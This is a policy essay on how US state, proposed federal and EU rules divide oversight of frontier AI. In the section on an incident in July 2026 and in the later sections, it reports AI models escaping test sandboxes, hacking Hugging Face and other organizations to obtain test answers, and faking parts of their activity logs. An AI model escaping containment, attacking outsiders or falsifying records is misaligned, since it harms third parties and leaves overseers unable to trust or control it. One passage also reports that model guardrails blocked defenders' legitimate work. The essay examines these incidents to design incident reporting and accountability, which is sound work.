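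### California, New York and Illinois

All three state laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. None requires a state official to approve a model before its release.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

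Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer that barely meets the revenue test.

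SB 53 does not require an outside audit, and it leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. The attorney general can therefore act against a developer that violates its own framework but has much less power over one whose framework commits it to too little. The law also bars California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

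New York's RAISE Act assigns oversight to an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the state, and registration has opened, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York does not require an audit either.

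Illinois oversees frontier AI under SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The state's emergency management agency receives incident reports, and the attorney general enforces the law.

From January, a developer may have to report the same incident to three state agencies. The extra paperwork is modest, since a company can write one report to meet the shortest deadline and send it to all three. California's emergency office may accept an equivalent federal report instead of the state one, but there is no federal reporting rule yet.

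### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have written CAISI into law, authorized $100 million a year for it, and preempted state laws on AI model development for three years. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the privacy think tank FPF, notes that the draft also covered subjects such as workforce training and AI literacy.

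In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of writing rules and receiving reports. A developer's duties would grow with its size:

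- Every frontier developer would publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the Under Secretary about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also register, publish a safety framework and follow it. An outside auditor would check each year whether they had.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization.

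The auditor would check whether a company did what it promised in its framework, while the verification organization would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough. The bill's test for "good enough" is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a broad judgment to give a private firm.

The developer would choose and hire its verifier, but the Under Secretary would license verifiers and could revoke a license. The verifier would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings before the Under Secretary saw them. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. A victim of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for willful misconduct that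 caused death or serious injury.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and verifiers' findings, and could sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. If the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would be put on hold. The food-labeling law gives states a similar role.

Only the Commerce Secretary could stop a model. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The decision would come by day 40, leaving at least five days to issue a final order before a 45-day provisional order lapsed. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding based on current facts.

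These orders could cover a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. A developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but courts could review a provisional order on its own only for constitutional claims. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

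The July bill's preemption clause would bar states and their localities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. A state might argue that a duty it imposed before the federal law passed is not "new" and so is not barred. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules on how businesses use AI, protections for children, and control over the AI their agencies buy. Unlike in the June draft, the clause has no expiry date.

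### The competing bills

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, from November, would instead make the federal rules a floor. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte has not joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media had asked the Senate for a federal floor, in a letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition also wanted the government, rather than companies, to set binding safety standards, which the revised bill does not include.

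Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the proposed SAFE AI Act on November 19. Jacobs describes the act as "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy, a Utah Republican, says it would leave room for her state's own safeguards (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under a discussion draft that followed about two weeks later, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them.

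The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect after 18 months. California's law, along with those of New York and Illinois, would remain the main source of mandatory rules for much of that time.

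Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organizations for testing.

Senate leaders have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), relaying a Reuters report in September, said the bill's terms included a duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes and a federal power to block some releases, which companies could contest in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not agreed on who should run the safety tests. On September 29, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat working with him, said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).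 Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

| Proposal | Who sets safety requirements | Who tests or verifies | Who can stop a model | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Developers, within minimum rules from a Commerce official | Licensed private organizations | Commerce Secretary, through 45- and 90-day orders | Preempted in three areas |
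| FRONTIER Act, November | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations | The federal government | Remain |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The federal government | Government evaluators | Commerce Secretary | Remain |
| MONITOR Act | A new Commerce regulator | Independent verification organizations | The federal government, by refusing a license | Remain |
| Senate talks | A general duty to prevent catastrophes | Undecided | The federal government, subject to court review | Overridden |

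Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. In the opinion piece *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now.

Recent proposals would preempt far less state law than earlier ones. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Of the five proposals in the table, the three most recent would leave stricter state laws in place. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a new Congress with different committee chairs.

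### Models below the threshold

The July FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is convenient because a developer can measure computation before anyone knows what a model can do, and it spares small companies. But it works only if the dangerous models are the ones that take the most computation to train.

It now looks doubtful that a threshold of 10^26 training operations captures the most advanced models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, from December 2026, Anthropic states that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic is among the few US companies with the most advanced models, yet a law with this threshold would not treat most of those models as frontier models.

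Suppose a company trains one model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. A year later, using better methods, it trains a more capable one from scratch with 0.6 × 10^26. Under the July bill, the company would be a frontier developer because of the first model, but its duties would not extend to the second. If the company lost control of the second model, it would not have to report the incident, and the Commerce Secretary could not use the emergency power to shut the model down.

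Two other clauses in the July bill would make this gap harder to close. The Under Secretary is supposed to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, but may only raise it, so lowering it would take an act of Congress. The preemption clause covers AI developers of any size and has no computation threshold, so a state could not require a report about the second model either. The state could still use its general laws, such as consumer protection laws.

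The gap has some limits. The bill counts computation that a developer adds later through fine-tuning and similar changes, so a company could not avoid the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages. An emergency order against a frontier model would also normally cover any later model trained largely on that model's outputs, even a small one, but only after the Secretary had issued the order.

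SB 53 has the same threshold, but California can change it without waiting for Congress. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The June federal draft was also more flexible than the July bill because it would have let the Commerce Secretary update key definitions by rule.

### How the European Union divides the work

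The European Union's AI Act divides oversight between the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and authorities in each member country. The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that make general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the products built with them. For example, if a Spanish employer buys hiring software that runs on an American company's model, a Spanish authority oversees the software and the Commission oversees the model.

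The AI Office and national authorities may need the same facts if the software goes wrong, because the fault could lie in either the model or the product. A national authority that cannot get the information it needs about a model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office can also supervise a product directly when the same company makes the product and its model. Developers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

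The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. Fines go up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is up to $1.5 billion, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

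The EU can order its member countries to set up the authorities that the AI Act requires, but the anti-commandeering rule prevents Congress from doing the same to the states.

The EU also has a lower computation threshold, 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the American figure. It presumes that a general-purpose model whose training took more than that poses "systemic risk" and so needs extra safety measures. The more capable model in the earlier example, at 0.6 × 10^26 operations, would be at six times the EU threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose such a risk.

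## Which features suit AI safety institutions

Most of the arrangements that worked for older technologies depended on some fact about the technology or the agencies overseeing it. Gas pipes stay in one place, for example, and states that took over nuclear materials already had staff who understood radiation. Before copying an arrangement for frontier AI, a designer should check whether the fact it depended on is also true for AI.

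Six features of frontier AI matter most when dividing its oversight among agencies. Only about five companies build these models, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Each company trains a model once and offers the same model in every state. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can copy the model, so a recall may not reach every copy. Few people know how to test the models, and many of them work for the developers. Some test results would help an attacker or contain national-security secrets. Finally, the technology changes quickly.

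An incident in July 2026 bears on almost every choice. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, reports that the models escaped around July 9 through a previously unknown software flaw. From July 11 to 13 they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI did not find evidence of the escape until July 18 or 19. By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked three organizations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026).

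### Federal rules for building models, state rules for using them

Dividing oversight of cars from oversight of drivers worked because officials could tell the two apart, and because carmakers saved a lot by selling one design everywhere. The savings from a single design are larger for AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that a model costs a great deal to develop and relatively little to serve to each customer, and that a developer can build many products on it. They suggest that the line between development and deployment is a natural place to start dividing authority.

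Frazier, in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, argues that states should be free to regulate how people use AI within their borders but should not govern its training at all. A training run can take months and cost a billion dollars, so a developer can't afford to train one model for California and another for everyone else. California's rules would therefore change the model used by people in Ohio, who have no vote in California. By contrast, when California restricted the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, farmers elsewhere could build new pens for only the animals they sold there.

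This is a good argument against state rules on what goes into a model. It is much weaker against the frontier laws that states have passed, which mostly require companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. A developer can send a report to three states without retraining its model. Frazier also claims that Congress's inaction on a national issue does not entitle states to step in. Rubenstein takes the opposite view, and his legal argument is stronger, since preemption requires a federal law. Courts can strike down a state law that burdens interstate commerce too heavily, but the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to California's pork law in 2023.

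The R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, makes the practical case for national rules. It counts more than 1,100 AI-related proposals in 2025 and warns of a "Sacramento effect," in which California's rules become the national standard by default. It expects small companies to suffer most, because states disagree on who counts as a "developer."

Counting proposed bills exaggerates the patchwork of state AI laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that 41 states passed 107 laws on AI in 2024, most of them narrow. For example, 22 states acted against AI-generated sexual imagery, and 17 regulated AI in political advertising. Bullock expects most state bills to fail and nearly all the rest to place no real burden on developers. Rubenstein partly blames the industry for the patchwork, because it lobbied against national rules and left a gap for states to fill.

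The two sides have similar positions on regulating the use of AI. R Street would let states keep their consumer protection, civil rights and injury laws and continue issuing permits for data centers. David Beier, a former White House adviser who supports strong safety rules, makes a similar proposal in *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review. He would have the federal government lead on national security and cybersecurity, while states keep injury law and control over the power and water that data centers use.

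The line between building and using a model is harder to draw than either side suggests. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) discusses state laws on chatbots that talk to children. These laws regulate the company running the chatbot, but the company may have to change how it trains the model to comply. A court might well treat such a law as a rule on development. In 2012, the Supreme Court similarly struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law protected from state rules.

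A statute should list the duties it reserves to the federal government, such as testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon. If it said only that "development" is a federal matter, courts would have to decide which of dozens of state laws it preempts.

### State rules until a federal rule replaces them

Rubenstein gives a good defense of state experiments. States can try several approaches at once and correct their mistakes sooner than Congress would. A state bill that might pass also forces companies to take a position. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had all said they supported government oversight, but opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill that the governor vetoed. Rubenstein concedes that differing rules are expensive, especially for small companies, and that states with less expertise may protect their residents less well.

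State experiments with frontier AI laws are also hard to evaluate by comparing states. Researchers could compare injuries under state and federal workplace inspectors because the two groups covered different workplaces. But people in New York and Ohio use the same models, so comparing the two states can't show whether New York's law made the models safer. State laws on frontier AI are more useful as drafts for Congress. Bullock notes that some transparency provisions in the federal discussion draft of June 2026 come almost word for word from California's SB 53.

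States also face limits that Congress would not. xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and according to Bullock, California has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois will require auditors to have "demonstrated competence," but its law does not explicitly let any agency define what that means. The Commerce Department has much more experience writing technical rules. Bullock wants it to start building expertise now, because it can't hire and train a capable staff during a crisis.

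The railroad clause, which lets state rules stand until a federal rule covers the same subject, suits this situation best. It depends on a federal agency that can write good rules, and such an agency hardly exists yet for AI. But the clause would at least keep state rules in force while Congress built one.

Khan shows how oversight could lapse if Congress displaced state laws before federal rules were ready. She examined a plan OpenAI published in June 2026 to copy the main state safety laws into federal law and then preempt them. Congress can preempt a state law in a day, but nobody has agreed on how to measure some of the risks the federal rules would cover, such as loss of control. She compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government still had not settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report. If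 that law had canceled state reporting rules the day it passed, companies might have gone four years without reporting to anyone.

Federal law should therefore preempt state law one subject at a time, when a federal rule on that subject takes effect. Under the narrow preemption that Bullock favors, a federal law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies could displace state laws on the same subject, but not state laws on self-driving cars.

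### Where a floor would work

A federal floor works when people can easily tell which of two rules is stricter. Reporting deadlines meet that condition, because a company that reports within New York's 72 hours also meets California's limit of 15 days. Audits do too, since requiring a yearly outside audit is clearly stricter than requiring none.

Rules on what a model may say or do often fail the test. Requiring models to refuse more questions about hacking sounds stricter, but a state that did so might make its own hospitals easier to attack, because people defending a network need to ask many of the same questions as attackers. When Hugging Face tried to use American models to trace the July attack, the models' safety guardrails got in the way, so it used a Chinese model that anyone can download, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following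 OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*.

Congress could set minimum requirements for reporting and audits, and let states exceed them. If Congress regulates which dangerous requests a model must refuse, a single national rule would be better, with exceptions for verified defenders.

### One standard with many enforcers

States can enforce national food-labeling rules because an official can read a label in any grocery store. Some AI duties are almost as easy to check. Any state attorney general can see whether a company has published its safety framework, or learn from a hospital that a developer failed to report an attack. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company tested a model properly, and 50 attorneys general could not all hire people qualified to judge the testing.

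State enforcement would help if a federal agency were slow or unwilling to act. California's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI's July incident, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The main danger is that states could interpret a vague standard differently. If a federal law required "reasonable" precautions and every state could enforce it, a company might face 50 interpretations of "reasonable".

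A sensible compromise would let states sue over missed deadlines, missing documents and false statements, and have one federal agency decide whether a model is safe enough. However, a single regulator can hold up useful products, as Fu and Phillips-Robins warn, or ignore a danger. States should be able to petition the agency about a particular model and get a public answer by a deadline.

### State inspectors under federal audit

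State-run programs make sense for gas pipes and radioactive materials because inspectors must visit thousands of sites across the country. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and most of their relevant employees live in California, according to Bullock. A program like the one for radioactive materials would give nearly all the work to California. It would also divide a small supply of experts between two governments, and state employees might lack the clearances to see the most sensitive results.

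The arrangement fits the use of AI much better. State health departments already inspect hospitals. If Congress set minimum safeguards for AI agents that can change patients' records, the same inspectors could check for them during visits they already make. There would be thousands of sites, but the inspectors would already know them. A federal agency could review the states' work every few years, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does.

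### Public and private examiners

Someone still has to examine the AI models themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied who does this work in nine high-risk areas, including aircraft safety, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio devices and company accounts. It scored each area on how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could get hurt, how much it costs to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. It found that government bodies did more of the work where these scores were high and where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, for example, government bodies help design the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only oversees the auditors.

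Stein and colleagues derive three steps from this. The first is to assess how critical an examination is, using the same four factors. The second is to identify who has the staff, skills and access to do it, or could acquire them efficiently. The third is to choose the examiner who fits.

For AI, they conclude that government staff should take part directly in the most sensitive tests, such as examining a model's internals or giving it extra tools to see how dangerous it can become. Private firms could check a company's management and security, and run simpler tests that need only an ordinary user's access. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees.

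The study describes who does the work in each industry but doesn't evaluate how well they do it, and nine cases can't prove much. Some of the arrangements may exist for historical reasons. But two other arguments also favor government assessment. Bullock worries that auditors paid by the developer will compete to be the least troublesome. Khan notes that, with so few labs, government assessment could be both faster and more independent than a new private industry.

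Money is the main obstacle. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, a staff of 200 would cost $50 million, more than three times the current $15 million budget of CAISI, the federal testing office.

A staff shortage would weaken either of the systems that leading developers have proposed. OpenAI's plan would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, models would be released without evaluation. Anthropic has proposed letting the government block models that fail testing. With too few testers, models would either wait in a long queue or be tested hastily.

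### An accident board for AI

The NTSB can do without regulatory power because it can demand evidence, it can usually examine the wreckage, and a regulator has to respond to many of its recommendations. AI investigators currently have none of these advantages.

The evidence from an AI incident is mostly computer logs, which the developer controls. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate only the period from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

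Members of Congress have had little more success with letters. Rep. Casar's office complained that OpenAI's August 31 reply left out the logs he had asked for. A Republican senator then sent the company 16 questions with a deadline but no subpoena, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, lawyers who write about AI, have called for a federal body modeled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony, Common Dreams reports. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency that would find the root causes of serious AI incidents and recommend changes. The Aspen Policy Academy has designed a process for Utah to investigate AI incidents, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*. A state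 could investigate AI run by its own agencies or businesses this way, but it might have trouble getting logs from a developer in another state.

The transport model would suit AI well if a national board had the power to compel evidence and developers had a legal duty to preserve logs as soon as they suspected a sandbox escape. Incidents are frequent enough to keep a small board busy, and their causes matter to every developer. The board could publish how a sandbox failed while withholding details of the software flaw until companies had fixed it.

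Keeping the board separate from the regulator would help most with near misses. A company whose model almost escaped has less to fear from a board that can't fine it, so it is more likely to volunteer the information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and considers how systems run by regulators differ from those run by other agencies.

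A harder problem is that AI has no equivalent of the FAA for the board to persuade. Even in aviation, the NTSB found that the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations on avoiding collisions had contributed to the crash over the Potomac, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. Until Congress creates an AI regulator, it could require developers to respond publicly to the board's recommendations within 90 days, the same limit that applies to the Secretary of Transportation.

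### What local responders could know in advance

The 1986 law that requires companies to report hazardous chemicals to local fire departments works because a tank of ammonia stays at a known address. An AI agent can attack a hospital from anywhere, so sending descriptions of models to every fire department would be pointless.

A hospital under attack mostly needs to know where the attack is coming from and whom to call. Covino and colleagues recommend a common format for security alerts and reliable identifiers for AI agents that interact with critical infrastructure. Identifiers would help with well-behaved agents, but an agent that has stolen a password may not present its own identifier.

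Because there are few AI developers, a federal emergency desk could keep a 24-hour phone number for each of them. Developers could also tell the desk before they start a hacking test with safeguards switched off. If a hospital then reported a strange attack, the desk could ask every company running such a test to check its systems. County emergency managers would need only the desk's number and a plan for running the hospital without computers.

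### Expiry dates on preemption

An expiry date makes most sense when a technology is likely to outgrow its rules, as AI is. In November 2025, Bullock suggested limiting preemption to two years. He thought even three years might be too long, because ChatGPT had not existed three years earlier.

The time limit should start when the federal rule takes effect. If a two-year limit started when Congress passed the law, and the agency took 18 months to write its rules, only six months would remain to see how well the rules worked. Companies would dislike the prospect of facing state rules again, but that prospect gives them a reason to keep the federal rules credible.

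Only the preemption should expire. If the federal safety duties expired too, an opponent could abolish them just by delaying a vote. Frazier recommends expiry dates and independent reviews for state AI laws as well. These would be useful for rules on new uses of AI, because those rules may turn out to be unnecessary.

### A test that reaches a hospital

Suppose a developer in California is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills. An AI agent escapes from the test environment and breaks into the computers of a hospital in Ohio, looking for data that will help with its task. The hospital's laboratory system stops working. The staff disconnect the network, switch to paper records and send ambulances elsewhere. The developer discovers the escape nine days later, about as long as OpenAI took in July.

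Under current law, the developer may not have to tell any government. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

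Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face attack met every part of that definition. California's emergency services office told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold," Mission Local reports. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to an exception for safety evaluations. But the exception covers only evaluations designed to bring out deception, which a test of hacking skills may not be.

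In the hospital case, the duty to report could depend on whether a patient got worse during a longer ambulance drive. If one did, the developer's loss of control may have caused an injury, and the developer would have to tell California within 15 days of discovering the incident, or by day 24. If none did, it might never have to report. The developer would have to find out what happened to the patients from another state, probably without access to any medical records.

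One possible division would combine the features that suit AI best.

| Question | Under current law | Under the proposed division |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hear about it, and when? | California by day 24, if the escape injured someone; patients and the federal health department within 60 days of the hospital finding a large breach of medical records | The hospital calls the federal desk on the first day; the developer notifies the desk and the hospital within 24 hours of discovering an escape; both states get copies |
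| Who can order a stop? | No official has a power designed for this; a judge might, once someone has identified the developer | A federal official can halt the model for a few days, followed by a prompt hearing |
| Who investigates? | The FBI and state attorneys general, for violations of the law; researchers, if the developer agrees | An accident board finds the cause and can compel evidence; the FBI and attorneys general still handle violations |
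| Who helps the hospital? | Its contractors and nearby hospitals; federal cybersecurity staff if it asks | The same, plus the developer's engineers and access to an AI model that can help defend the network |
| Who pays for the damage? | The hospital can try to sue under state law | The same, because federal safety rules leave such lawsuits in place |

The government has already had to improvise a way to stop a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use, according to Bullock. Export controls would work poorly against an internal test, because American employees could continue it. Criminal law would not work much better, because prosecutors would generally have to show that a person intended the break-in.

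The proposed reporting duty would apply whether or not anyone was hurt. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the company send a brief notice while it deals with the emergency and a fuller report later. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that the agency receiving these notices should also help change the developer's security procedures. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has itself asked Congress to require written notice when a model gets around security controls.

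A short deadline would not have helped the hospital much, since the developer's 24 hours would have started on day nine. The federal desk is more important because it could have called each developer that had announced a hacking test on the first day. The company responsible might have found the escape within hours. That company could then have shut down the agent and told the hospital what the agent had done.

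Several gaps would remain. A law that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations could miss this one, so the reporting duty should cover any hacking test run with safeguards switched off. The hospital might also not realize that an AI agent carried out the attack, and then it might not call the desk.

If the agent had copied the model to a rented computer, an order to the developer would stop only the original. The official would need a separate power to order cloud companies to shut down copies, and the companies' help to find those copies. If the attack came from a model downloaded from a foreign developer, the desk might have nobody to call, and the hospital would depend on its own defenses and on how quickly outside experts could reach it.

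Secrecy could also prevent agencies from sharing information. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict how states may share what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, and federal officials might classify details of the model's abilities. Ohio needs to know whether other hospitals are in danger, not how the model works. The law should require the federal desk to pass on that warning immediately, even if the rest of the report stays secret.
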